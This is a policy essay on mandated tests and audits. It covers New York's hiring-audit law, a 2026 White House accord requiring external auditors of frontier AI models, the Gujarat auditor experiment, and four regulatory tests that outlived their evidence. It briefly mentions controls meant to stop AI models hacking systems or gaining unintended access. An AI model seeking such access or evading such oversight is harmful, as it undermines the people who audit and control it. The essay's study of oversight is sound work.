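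Several civil-rights groups opposed the bill. Tom Simonite reported in *WIRED* in January 2021 that Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project had organised a letter of objection, whose signatories included the NAACP and the AI Now Institute. Cahn wanted hiring software to be regulated, but feared that this bill would let discriminatory products receive a seal of approval. Pymetrics' lobbying for the bill is on record, but the claim that its support made the audit as narrow as it became is only an inference, since the city's consumer department chose the formulas after the bill had passed.

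The department also narrowed the definition of a covered tool. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The department's September 2022 draft definition included tools used "to overrule or modify" conclusions reached in other ways. The final rules dropped "modify". If a recruiter moves an applicant from third to eighth place because of a low score, the score has modified the recruiter's view without necessarily overruling it.

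The department's final rules did widen the definition in one respect, by dropping a technical condition about how developers had trained or refined a tool. But the test of how much weight the employer gives the output probably matters more in practice, because it lets employers conclude that they are not covered.

This narrowing hurt the firms that sell audits, because every employer outside the definition is a lost customer, but it suited employers and the makers of hiring software. Anyone who attributes it to "industry influence" would have to specify which industry, since these businesses wanted different things.

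They also drew different conclusions from the lack of auditing standards. Steve Lohr's May 2023 *New York Times* article, *A Hiring Law Blazes a Path for A.I. Regulation*, reports that BSA, a software trade group, called mandatory independent audits unfeasible because auditing was so new and had no standards or professional oversight. Lohr observed that the new field was a business opportunity for law firms, consultants and start-ups.

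### The White House accord

Three years later, on 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to a much harder kind of independent audit in the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI.

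According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should establish four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
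2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could therefore become another voluntary pledge that is later made law.

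Nothing yet enforces the companies' safety commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. External auditors do face that difficulty.

The accord defines that job only loosely. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not establish who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

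The third layer also has a validity problem that better-qualified auditors would not solve. An auditor who confirms that controls are "operating as intended" has compared them with the company's own intentions. Suppose a company's control is to spend one hour testing whether each new model can break into other computers. An auditor can truthfully report that the company always does the hour of testing, even if the test would miss most dangerous models.

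On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. Stan (2026) sets out the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, its AI division.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
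| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, but the standards for the controls are not due until a month after that. The auditor's findings have no deadline. For fuel tanks, by contrast, the EPA set the required performance before owners had to buy a test.

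Hiring the auditor before the standards are written can help a company, because an experienced auditor could warn it early that a proposed control is impossible to check. But an auditor who helps to write the standards will later have to judge their own advice. Desai gives a similar example, of a firm that helped to design the controls under review, as a reason to question an assessor's objectivity.

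The description of the auditor's job also became much broader between September and December. In September, the external auditor or evaluator was to assess whether a company's controls were working. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that usually examines procedures could do the first job reasonably well, but the second requires someone who can find dangerous behaviour in a model. The change may be loose drafting, but customers are likely to remember the broader promise.

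The companies that buy audits may end up writing the missing rules on what an audit has to include. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

### Auditors ask for rules

Firms that sell assessments quickly asked for rules about who may do them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. Three days after her article, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market protects the public and also "protects auditors who do the work properly from being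 undercut by those who don't".

A-LIGN and Schellman, then called BrightLine, both belonged to the group that wrote the 2015 guidance on penetration testing. They have years of experience with rules that required testing without defining a good test. They would also be well placed to win the work if accreditation favoured established audit firms.

Accountants already have a product for this market. On 19 October the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over its information systems, with AIUC-1, AIUC's own certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 includes technical tests that are repeated every quarter.

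The Journal of Accountancy describes the joint certification as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The six companies are due to have hired their auditors before then. A market is already forming around the certification. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become an accredited assessor for AIUC-1.

The accord came three weeks before the AICPA's announcement. The product must have taken longer than that to develop, so the accord is unlikely to have prompted it, though the accord may still bring in customers.

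The new certification has some advantages over a certificate that covers only management procedures. Someone tests the agent itself and repeats the tests every quarter, which suits products that change every few months. AIUC's connection with insurance could also help, because an insurer loses money when a system it has approved causes a claim. But the partners describe their product as a review of "business risk", and a company can be well protected against lawsuits and lost customers while its product harms people who have no contract with it. Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents cause fewer incidents.

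In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. The plan came out eight months before the accord. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor hired this December could honestly offer them. A company could keep its promise under the accord with the lowest level or something weaker.

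Brundage and colleagues also want a programme to accredit auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC. Their contributions do not commit their employers to the proposals.

Several measures in the plan would inconvenience auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

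A respectable economic argument supports what these sellers want. When customers can't tell a careful test from a hasty one, they have little reason to pay more for the careful one, and firms may stop offering it. A minimum standard can prevent this. The people who run the tests are also the most likely to know which shortcuts a standard has to forbid. Desai herself warns against a process so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

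But qualification rules have a mixed record in other occupations. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a review by the Obama White House, found that most studies had not shown that licensing improves the quality of services, though it often raises their price. Desai's proposals would help readers judge whether an assessor is competent and independent, but someone would still have to measure how many dangerous behaviours the assessor misses.

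### An experiment on who pays

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a court order, heavily polluting plants there had to have yearly environmental audits from 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The board licensed the auditors, so this was an accredited market.

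Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
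- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements
- independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated the readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. The engineers put the true figure at 59%, which means the auditors reported at most about 12% of the violations (7 / 59). Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

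Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, the typical plant under the new rules would be cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear if the board learned how much they polluted.

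Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the change in rules almost certainly caused these improvements. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the plants got them all together. Higher fees might have helped even if plants had still chosen their auditors, and the repeat measurements alone might have been enough. Gujarat's pollution board later began assigning auditors at random for its regular audits.

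The auditors' licences had not prevented the false reports. Many of the auditors worked under both sets of rules, and with the same skills they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. This is a strong reason to doubt that qualifications alone will make AI audits reliable. Qualifications are still useful, because even an honest auditor has to know how to measure pollution.

The six companies that signed the accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. New York's employers do the same with bias audits. These auditors may lie less often than those in Gujarat did, since a large audit firm has a reputation to lose and the fees in Gujarat were often too low to cover proper measurements. But an auditor who wants next year's contract can often please a client without inventing numbers, by agreeing to a narrow scope or a short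 deadline.

Some of Gujarat's remedies would be hard to copy. Gujarat has hundreds of plants and many auditors, while the accord covers six companies. Few outsiders have both the skill to examine the most advanced models and permission to see them, and random assignment accomplishes less when only two or three auditors are available. Central payment would be easier, since the companies could pay into a common fund that someone else controls.

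Repeating the measurements is the hardest part to transfer to AI testing. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with their own instrument and get a number in the same unit. When two red teams report different results for the same model, one may be protecting a client, or both may be honest and have used different attacks. A second team could still expose an auditor who reported tests that never took place, but it couldn't show that an auditor had tested too little until somebody established what a competent team ought to find.

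## Codified tests that outlived their evidence, and what changed them

Lawmakers who adopt an unproven test often expect to improve it when better evidence arrives, but that can take a long time. Regulators and standards bodies kept four older tests, for furniture, chemicals, cars and passwords, for 16 to 34 years after someone published a serious criticism of each.

### California's furniture test

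In the early 1970s, cigarette fires were killing many Californians. American lawmakers had tried and failed since the 1920s to require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, according to a 2012 Chicago Tribune investigation reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. California therefore tried to make furniture resist fire instead. A 1972 law required all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant and left a state bureau to define the term. The bureau did so in 1975 with Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117).

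The main test in TB 117 exposed the filling of a sofa or chair, usually polyurethane foam, to a small flame for 12 seconds. Laboratories tested each material separately, so the foam had no fabric over it. Most manufacturers passed by adding flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. Regulators interpreted a passing result to mean that a fire in the finished furniture would spread slowly enough for people to notice it and escape.

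Seven years later, Babrauskas, Lawson and colleagues (1982), in *Upholstered Furniture Heat Release Rates Measured With A Furniture Calorimeter*, burned 13 whole chairs and sofas at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). They used the oxygen each fire consumed to calculate how fast it gave off heat, since a fire releases about 13.1 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen almost regardless of what is burning. Two of the chairs differed only in their foam. One had foam that met California's rule, and the other had ordinary foam. The foam made no difference to the peak rate of heat release or the time taken to reach it. The fabric mattered much more. With the same filling, chairs covered in cotton peaked at less than half the rate of chairs covered in a common plastic fabric.

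The researchers lit the chairs with a gas burner that imitated a burning wastebasket, so treated foam might still have stopped a smaller flame. But in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* for replacing TB 117, the California Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation explains that a match held to a sofa lights the fabric first, and by the time the fire reaches the foam it is much larger than the test flame. The Bureau also cites research in which lightly treated foam worsened the damage from a smouldering cigarette. Smoking caused an estimated 44 of the roughly 50 deaths a year from furniture fires in California.

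Fire statistics support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Blum and Babrauskas, in *Flame Retardants in Furniture*, report that fire deaths fell no faster in California than in states without a furniture rule. However, *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance* notes that California's market was large enough to make treated furniture common throughout the country, so the other states are an imperfect comparison. Those states probably still had less treated furniture than California. According to *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children*, house dust in California contained 7 to 10 times more of the main flame retardant than dust elsewhere in the United States and Canada. A large benefit should therefore have shown up in the death rates, but a small one might not have.

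That flame retardant was PentaBDE, which a United Nations treaty banned in 2009. The United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. *Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (Babrauskas, Blum and colleagues, 2011) concluded that nobody had shown a measurable fire-safety benefit from TB 117 to weigh against the harm.

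Makers of cigarettes and flame retardants helped keep flame retardants in furniture. Cigarette makers wanted regulators to require changes to sofas instead of cigarettes. The Tribune found that their trade body paid a lobbyist who helped organise a national association of fire marshals. In 1992 the association asked for federal rules on flame-retardant furniture. One of its founders said the marshals had made their own decisions. Later, the three largest makers of flame retardants funded a group called Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition of firefighters, doctors and others. The group sponsored a burn surgeon who told legislators that babies had died in fires, but those fires never happened.

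The former head of Citizens for Fire Safety told a California Senate hearing in 2015 that the group had killed 58 of 60 bills in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015). This explains only part of the delay, because those bills concerned the chemicals, and the bureau could change the test by regulation. The group was also founded in 2007, 25 years after federal researchers had burned the chairs.

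The bureau published a new test, TB 117-2013, about a year after the Tribune series and 31 years after the 1982 experiment. In the new test, a lit cigarette smoulders in the crevice between small pads of foam covered in fabric. The test uses no open flame, so manufacturers no longer need to treat the foam to pass. The bureau adapted the method from a voluntary standard that 80% to 85% of American manufacturers already met. It decided against requiring a fire barrier between the fabric and the foam because the industry estimated that this would add $300 to $500 to the price of a sofa.

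The Vinyl Institute's *How is California Lowering Furniture Fire Safety?* (2014) objected to the loss of the flame test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016) estimates that about 170 Americans a year died in fires where smoking materials ignited furniture, and about 20 where a small flame did. Nobody had shown that the old test prevented any deaths.

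More seriously, the commission's staff knew of no study showing that the new test's small pads predict how full-size furniture smoulders. Their own similar test, which the commission had proposed in 2008, had failed when they tried it against real chairs. The standard foam and fabric also varied from batch to batch, which made the results less reliable. Staff expected the new test to cost the industry less than $5 million a year and to do very little good, and they advised against adopting it nationally.

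Congress adopted the test anyway in December 2020, when it passed the provisions of an industry bill as part of a huge spending package. The furniture makers' trade association had petitioned for the test in 2015 and then drafted the bill, according to AHFA's *Regulatory Compliance*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture* (2021) put the test into effect in June 2021, when up to 95% of furniture on the market already complied. The commission then dropped its 2008 proposal (*Standard for the Flammability of Residential Upholstered Furniture*, 2021).

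New sofas now carry a label saying they comply with the commission's flammability requirements, although the commission's staff had found no evidence that the test works. The law also bars states from setting other fire rules for furniture, so a state that developed a better test could not require it. States can still regulate flame retardants for health reasons. California has banned most of them in new furniture since 2020, according to the Green Science Policy Institute's *Flame Retardants in Furniture*.

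### The LD50 poisoning test

The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan devised the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of animals, in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927). He wanted to compare batches of drugs whose strength varied, such as digitalis, a heart medicine made from foxgloves. He chose the halfway point because a small change in dose has the largest effect on the number of deaths there, so a given number of animals yields the most precise estimate.

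Regulators later used the number to judge how dangerous pesticides, drugs and industrial chemicals were to people, which required different evidence. A laboratory that tests two batches of digitalis side by side can ignore most peculiarities of its rats, because they affect both results in the same way. Those peculiarities matter a great deal when rats are used to predict how a solvent would affect a factory worker.

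In 1968 Morrison, Quinton and Reinert questioned the purpose and value of the test. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless made it an international standard in 1981 as Test Guideline 401. The same year, Zbinden and Flury-Roversi published a long critical review in *Archives of Toxicology*. One of the main complaints was false precision. When dozens of laboratories tested the same chemicals in a European comparison, their results for a single chemical differed several-fold, although each laboratory could report a narrow margin of error for its own figure.

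Using more animals does not solve this problem. If *b* is the typical difference between laboratories and *w* the chance error from a single animal, both on a logarithmic scale, the typical error of a result from *n* animals is

√(*b*² + *w*²/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose laboratories typically differ by a factor of 1.5, and chance adds an error of the same size when a laboratory uses ten animals.

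| Animals | 95% margin that the laboratory would report | 95% margin including differences between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within a factor of 2.2 | Within a factor of 3.1 |
| 40 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2.4 |
| 100 | Within a factor of 1.3 | Within a factor of 2.3 |

The last 60 animals make the result look much more precise but add little actual precision. Regulators seldom needed that precision. European law, for example, sorted chemicals into wide bands and classed any substance with an oral LD50 between 200 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight as "harmful".

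Agreement between countries was probably the main reason the test stayed in use. Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries must accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed an OECD guideline. This prevents much duplicate testing, but it also gave a company selling in twenty countries good reason to run the test that all twenty would accept, even if some no longer wanted it. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in 1988 that it did not require the classical LD50, but companies could still use Guideline 401 for another 14 years.

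In 1984, British toxicologists proposed an alternative, the fixed-dose procedure, which the OECD adopted in 1992 after trials in several countries. The laboratory gives a few animals one of a small set of doses and looks for clear signs of poisoning instead of counting deaths. The doses correspond to the legal bands, so the result shows the regulator which band the substance belongs in. Two more methods that use fewer animals followed in 1996 and 1998. One of them still estimates the LD50, which American regulators wanted for some purposes, and the OECD revised that method before giving up the old test.

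The OECD deleted Guideline 401 in December 2002, 21 years after adopting it and 34 years after the 1968 criticism. The new methods spare many animals, and laboratories no longer claim precision that nobody needs. The methods still rely on rats to predict what will poison people, so the change did little to settle whether results in rats apply to people, the harder part of the validity problem.

### Europe's driving cycle

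Until 2017, a new car model in the European Union had to pass an emissions test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about twenty minutes. The urban part of the pattern dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster section in the early 1990s. The pattern was very gentle, and one acceleration from standstill to 50 km/h took 26 seconds.

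The test was fairly reliable because every laboratory used the same speeds and similar temperatures. Governments took its results to show how much fuel a car would use and how much it would pollute on the road. They based car taxes on the official carbon dioxide figure, and from 2009 the EU also used it to set legal targets for manufacturers.

In *Cycle-Beating and the EU Test Cycle for Cars* (1998), Per Kågeson warned that manufacturers could design cars to perform better on the test cycle than in traffic. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, later compared official figures with fuel records from many drivers. It found that real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 40% above it for those sold in 2015.

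The average official figure fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over the same period, a drop of 29%. Allowing for the gap, the real figures were about

170 × 1.09 = 185 and 120 × 1.40 = 168

which is a drop of only 9%. About two thirds of the apparent progress existed only in the laboratory.

The growth of the gap suggests that manufacturers were getting better at the test itself. If the cycle had merely been too gentle, official figures would have been too low by a similar percentage every year, and buyers could still have used them to compare cars. The rules gave manufacturers many ways to improve their results, such as choosing favourable tyres and starting with a fully charged battery. More use of air conditioning may explain a little of the growth, since the cycle ran with it switched off.

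Replacing the cycle was difficult because a more realistic test would raise the official figure for nearly every car. That would increase some drivers' taxes and make it harder for manufacturers to meet targets that lawmakers had set using the old test. Manufacturers had also spent years tuning engines to the cycle. Regulators wanted a replacement that other countries would accept, so they negotiated one through the United Nations.

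The change began before the Volkswagen scandal, which often gets the credit for it. The United Nations adopted the new laboratory cycle in March 2014, and EU governments approved a first set of rules for road tests in May 2015. In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions with portable equipment on the road, in a study the ICCT had commissioned. The scandal probably made it harder for governments to delay or weaken the road tests further.

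Both tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017, 19 years after Kågeson's report. Governments initially let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The European Commission's scientists wrote software to convert results from the new cycle into old-cycle equivalents, so that the existing carbon dioxide targets could still be applied.

The new cycle also understates emissions on the road. In 2024 the Commission published data from the fuel meters that new cars have to carry. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much as theirs. The Commission now collects this data routinely, so it no longer has to wait for an outside organisation to find drivers willing to share their records.

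### The 90-day password

The last case is a security rule rather than a security test, although assessors test whether firms follow it. Visa's 2004 card standard, which also introduced the yearly penetration test, required firms to make users change their passwords at least every 90 days. An assessor can check this just by looking at a system's settings.

The idea was much older. The US Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) gave the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as

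*P* = *L* × *R* / *S*

where *L* is the lifetime of the password, *R* the number of guesses per day and *S* the number of possible passwords. If an attacker can make 1,000 guesses a day and there are 10 million possible passwords, the probability is 0.9% for a password that lasts 90 days and 3.6% for one that lasts 360.

Frequent changes help less than the comparison suggests, because the attacker can start again on each new password. Over 360 days and four passwords, the chance of guessing at least one is 1 − 0.991⁴, or 3.55%. The three extra changes reduce the risk by a twentieth of a percentage point. Chiasson and van Oorschot showed in 2015 that even the greatest possible benefit is limited. If an attacker can make as many guesses as there are possible passwords, they are certain to guess one that never changes. If the user changes it at random after every guess, the attacker still succeeds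 about 63% of the time.

A better argument for the rule is that it locks out someone who has already stolen a password. But a thief can do plenty of damage in the days or weeks before the next change, and many people choose a new password that resembles the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied more than 7,000 old university accounts for *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). For about 17% of the accounts, they could work out the next password from an earlier one within five guesses.

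The computer scientist Eugene Spafford publicly criticised forced password changes in 2006, two years after the card standard adopted them. NIST, whose earlier guidance had supported regular changes, advised against forcing them in June 2017 unless there was evidence that someone had stolen the password. In 2025 it made this advice a requirement for organisations that follow its guidelines.

The current version of the standard that Visa started, from June 2024, keeps the 90-day rule only where a password is the sole proof of identity. Even there, a firm may instead analyse the security of its accounts continuously and decide in real time whether to allow access. The PCI Security Standards Council introduced these exceptions in 2022, 16 years after Spafford's criticism. It has also raised the minimum password length from seven characters to 12, which does far more to prevent guessing.

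But the standard also extended the rule. Companies that provide services to other firms previously only had to advise their customers on when to change passwords. Since 31 March 2025, almost eight years after NIST's reversal, they have had to either enforce the 90-day limit or analyse accounts in real time for customers who use only a password to reach card data. The Council's stated reason is that a long-lived password gives criminals more time to crack it, much the same argument as in 1985.

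No industry obviously profited from the rule. It may have lasted partly because it was easy to check and risky to drop. A security manager who kept it risked only complaints from colleagues, while one who followed NIST's advice in 2018 could have failed the card assessment. In Nevada, where state law protects merchants that comply with the card standard from liability, the firm could also have lost that protection.

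### Why the tests lasted

| Test | Became a common requirement | Early published criticism | Changed | Years from criticism to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB 117 | 1975 | 1982 | 2013 | 31 |
| LD50 | 1981, as an OECD guideline | 1968 | 2002 | 34 |
| European driving cycle | Early 1990s, in its full form | 1998 | 2017 | 19 |
| 90-day password | 2004, in the card standard | 2006 | 2022, in part | 16 |

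The delays may be longer than this, since someone may have published similar doubts earlier.

A bad test can last for decades without lobbying, although lobbying can prolong its life. Sellers' interests are the best-documented cause of delay, but mainly in the furniture case. Car makers also gained from a lenient test, but as the companies being tested. No comparable interest is evident for passwords. Chemical companies had to pay for LD50 tests, and many would presumably have preferred to buy fewer animals.

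The need for agreement between countries clearly slowed the replacement of the LD50 and the driving cycle, but it cannot be the whole explanation either. California's bureau took 31 years to change TB 117, although it needed no other government's consent, and the Council can revise the card standard at any time.

Comparability with old data mattered most for cars, because taxes and targets were based on the old figures. Toxicologists also had some reason to keep the LD50, because they had decades of results to compare with new ones. For sofas and passwords, comparability hardly mattered. Sunk investment, as an explanation, also fits the car industry best. American furniture makers had built their supply chains around treated foam, but they supported the smoulder test once it was proposed, because untreated foam is cheaper and most of them already met the voluntary standard.

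Protection from liability is a plausible reason firms kept the password rule, but the evidence is indirect. No survey has established how many kept forced changes for that reason and how many never reconsidered them.

In all four cases, those harmed by the test had little influence over it. Families breathed dust from treated foam, city residents breathed diesel exhaust, office workers had to invent a new password every three months, and laboratory animals could not object. This pattern fits the cases better than the other explanations do, but it is loose enough to fit many regulations that changed quickly.

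### What finally changed them

In every case, independent data came early but was not enough to change the test. California kept its test for three decades after the federal researchers' experiment, which was about as clear as such evidence gets.

Scandal better predicts when TB 117 changed, since the bureau had a new test within about a year of the newspaper investigation. A scandal also sped up the introduction of road tests for cars, which were already coming. Guideline 401 and the password rule changed without any comparable scandal, although animal-welfare groups had campaigned against the LD50 for years.

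California's bureau and the card industry's Council had the simplest amendment procedures of the four, but neither acted quickly. The bureau's procedure helped only once the bureau had decided to act. For a testing rule to keep up with the evidence, somebody may therefore need a duty to review it as well as the power to change it.

A replacement was ready in all four cases when the change came, but it took a long time to have an effect. The OECD kept Guideline 401 for ten years after adopting its first alternative, and the voluntary smoulder standard had existed since the late 1990s. A replacement seems almost necessary for change, since regulators rarely abolish a test without replacing it. This gives some power to whoever has an alternative prepared. In the furniture case, that was the industry, whose alternative was a test that most manufacturers already passed and that nobody had validated.

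Four cases cannot show how often codified tests outlive their evidence. These four are well known because they lasted too long, while a test that regulators corrected within two years gets much less attention. Adding the four-fifths rule, which is now more than fifty years old, would not remove this selection bias. Comparing the cases can suggest how delays happen, but estimating how often they happen would require listing every test that legislatures and agencies adopted in some period and checking what became of each.

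### A test that held up better

Since 1988 the United Kingdom has required both the fabric and the filling of furniture to resist ignition. An evaluation by the University of Surrey found 138 fewer deaths from fires that started in upholstered furniture in 1997 than in 1988. This is encouraging, but smoke alarms went from rare to common in British homes over the same years, and the count cannot separate their effect from that of the furniture rules. British manufacturers mostly comply by using flame retardants, and *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* reports that UK house dust has some of the world's highest concentrations of them.

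The American mattress test has better evidence behind it. Since 2007, a mattress's heat release must not peak above 200 kilowatts when gas burners simulate burning bedding. NIST developed the method with the mattress industry, according to *New Thinking on Flame Retardants*, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission forecast that the rule would prevent up to 270 deaths a year. Manufacturers can comply by wrapping the filling in a barrier material, and some of these materials do not burn even without added chemicals.

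*Estimating the Impact of 16 CFR 1633 on Bed Fire Outcomes* (Gilbert et al., NIST, 2020) compared fires that began in beds with fires that began in upholstered furniture, which had no such national rule. Deaths fell much more steeply in bed fires. Smoke alarms and the decline in smoking should have affected both kinds of fire, so the difference is more likely to come from the mattresses. The comparison is observational, and NIST was assessing a method it had helped to create, but the evidence is still far stronger than any for TB 117.

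The mattress test has a plausible advantage over California's TB 117 because it burns a whole mattress and measures heat release, which largely determines how quickly a fire spreads through a room. TB 117 measured how a piece of bare foam reacted to a small flame. In the 1982 experiment, peak heat release ranged from 370 kilowatts for the best chair or sofa to 3,120 for the worst, and TB 117 results did not distinguish the better foam-filled pieces from the worse ones.

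## How a law can require testing without fixing an unproven test

Lawmakers who want to require AI tests face much the same choice as California did over sofas. They can wait until someone shows that a test works, or require it now and risk keeping a bad test for decades.

Waiting for the science is also dangerous, because harm may come first. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a laboratory trial of AI's help with biology that took four people more than a year. AI companies launched four new leading models while it ran. Because safeguards take time to develop, METR advises companies to start work on them before a trial shows they are needed.

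A duty to test can also produce the missing evidence. EPA paid to measure leak tests because it had to write a rule about them, and New York's hiring law produced the audits in which researchers found the law's flaws. Definitions often follow the mandate. The card industry began requiring penetration tests years before it explained how they differ from scans. But a duty to test helps researchers only if people outside the firm see the results. None of the main penetration-testing rules requires firms to publish their results, which may be one reason nobody knows whether the tests prevent breaches.

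An unproven test can give false assurance, and it can stay in law for decades. Compulsory tests also cost money. The trial that METR describes cost $1.9 million. If 1,000 firms each bought a hasty $4,000 penetration test every year, they would spend $4 million a year, about twice the cost of the trial, without learning whether the test works. METR considers skilled people scarcer than money, so a weak compulsory test might do more damage by taking up their time than through its price.

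The argument for acting early mainly supports making firms test and report, while the argument against it is mainly about how people treat a pass, so both can be right. A law can require a test immediately and specify that a pass doesn't count as proof of safety until someone has validated the test.

### Design choices and their costs

A law can require an outcome and leave the method open, as the fuel-tank rule does. Vendors can then improve their methods without a change in the law. This approach needs a unit of measurement and someone to check the vendors' claims. AI safety has no such unit, but a law could set a standard for the testers, such as finding a given share of the faults that an outside checker has planted. But testers would then have a reason to practise on the kinds of fault that the checker tends to plant.

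When legislators require whichever edition of a standard is current, they accept future changes, including any mistakes, before seeing them. They could instead cite a fixed edition and give an agency six months to accept or reject each new one, with reasons. The agency would need staff who understand the standard well enough to reject a flawed edition.

A sunset clause ends a duty on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Such a clause would have made California reconsider its furniture test long before 31 years had passed. But it also lets anyone who wants no rule at all end the duty by delaying the renewal. A review clause is safer because the duty continues while an agency assesses the evidence, although the agency may complete its review and change nothing. Lawmakers could guard against that by providing that a pass no longer counts as proof of compliance unless a review supports the test.

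Audit results may need to expire much sooner than the law that requires the audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding about an AI company, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. Frequent reviews cost more, and customers would have to check whether a certificate is still valid.

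When a law requires firms to publish their methods and raw results, outsiders can find errors, as they did in New York's audits. But the requirement also gives firms a reason to avoid the test, and in biology the raw answers might help an attacker. A law could instead require firms to send sensitive results to a regulator and approved researchers, with only the counts made public.

Published counts can still mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that American regulators require on self-driving cars. The federal crash reports are not adjusted for distance driven, so a company may report more crashes only because it has more cars on the road. California's older reports counted how often automated driving was disengaged during tests, but each company chose its own routes and conditions. These reports help regulators notice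 problems, but they can't show which company's cars are safest. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that states, before anyone compares systems, which ability the claim is about, what the data measure and how many chances each system had to fail.

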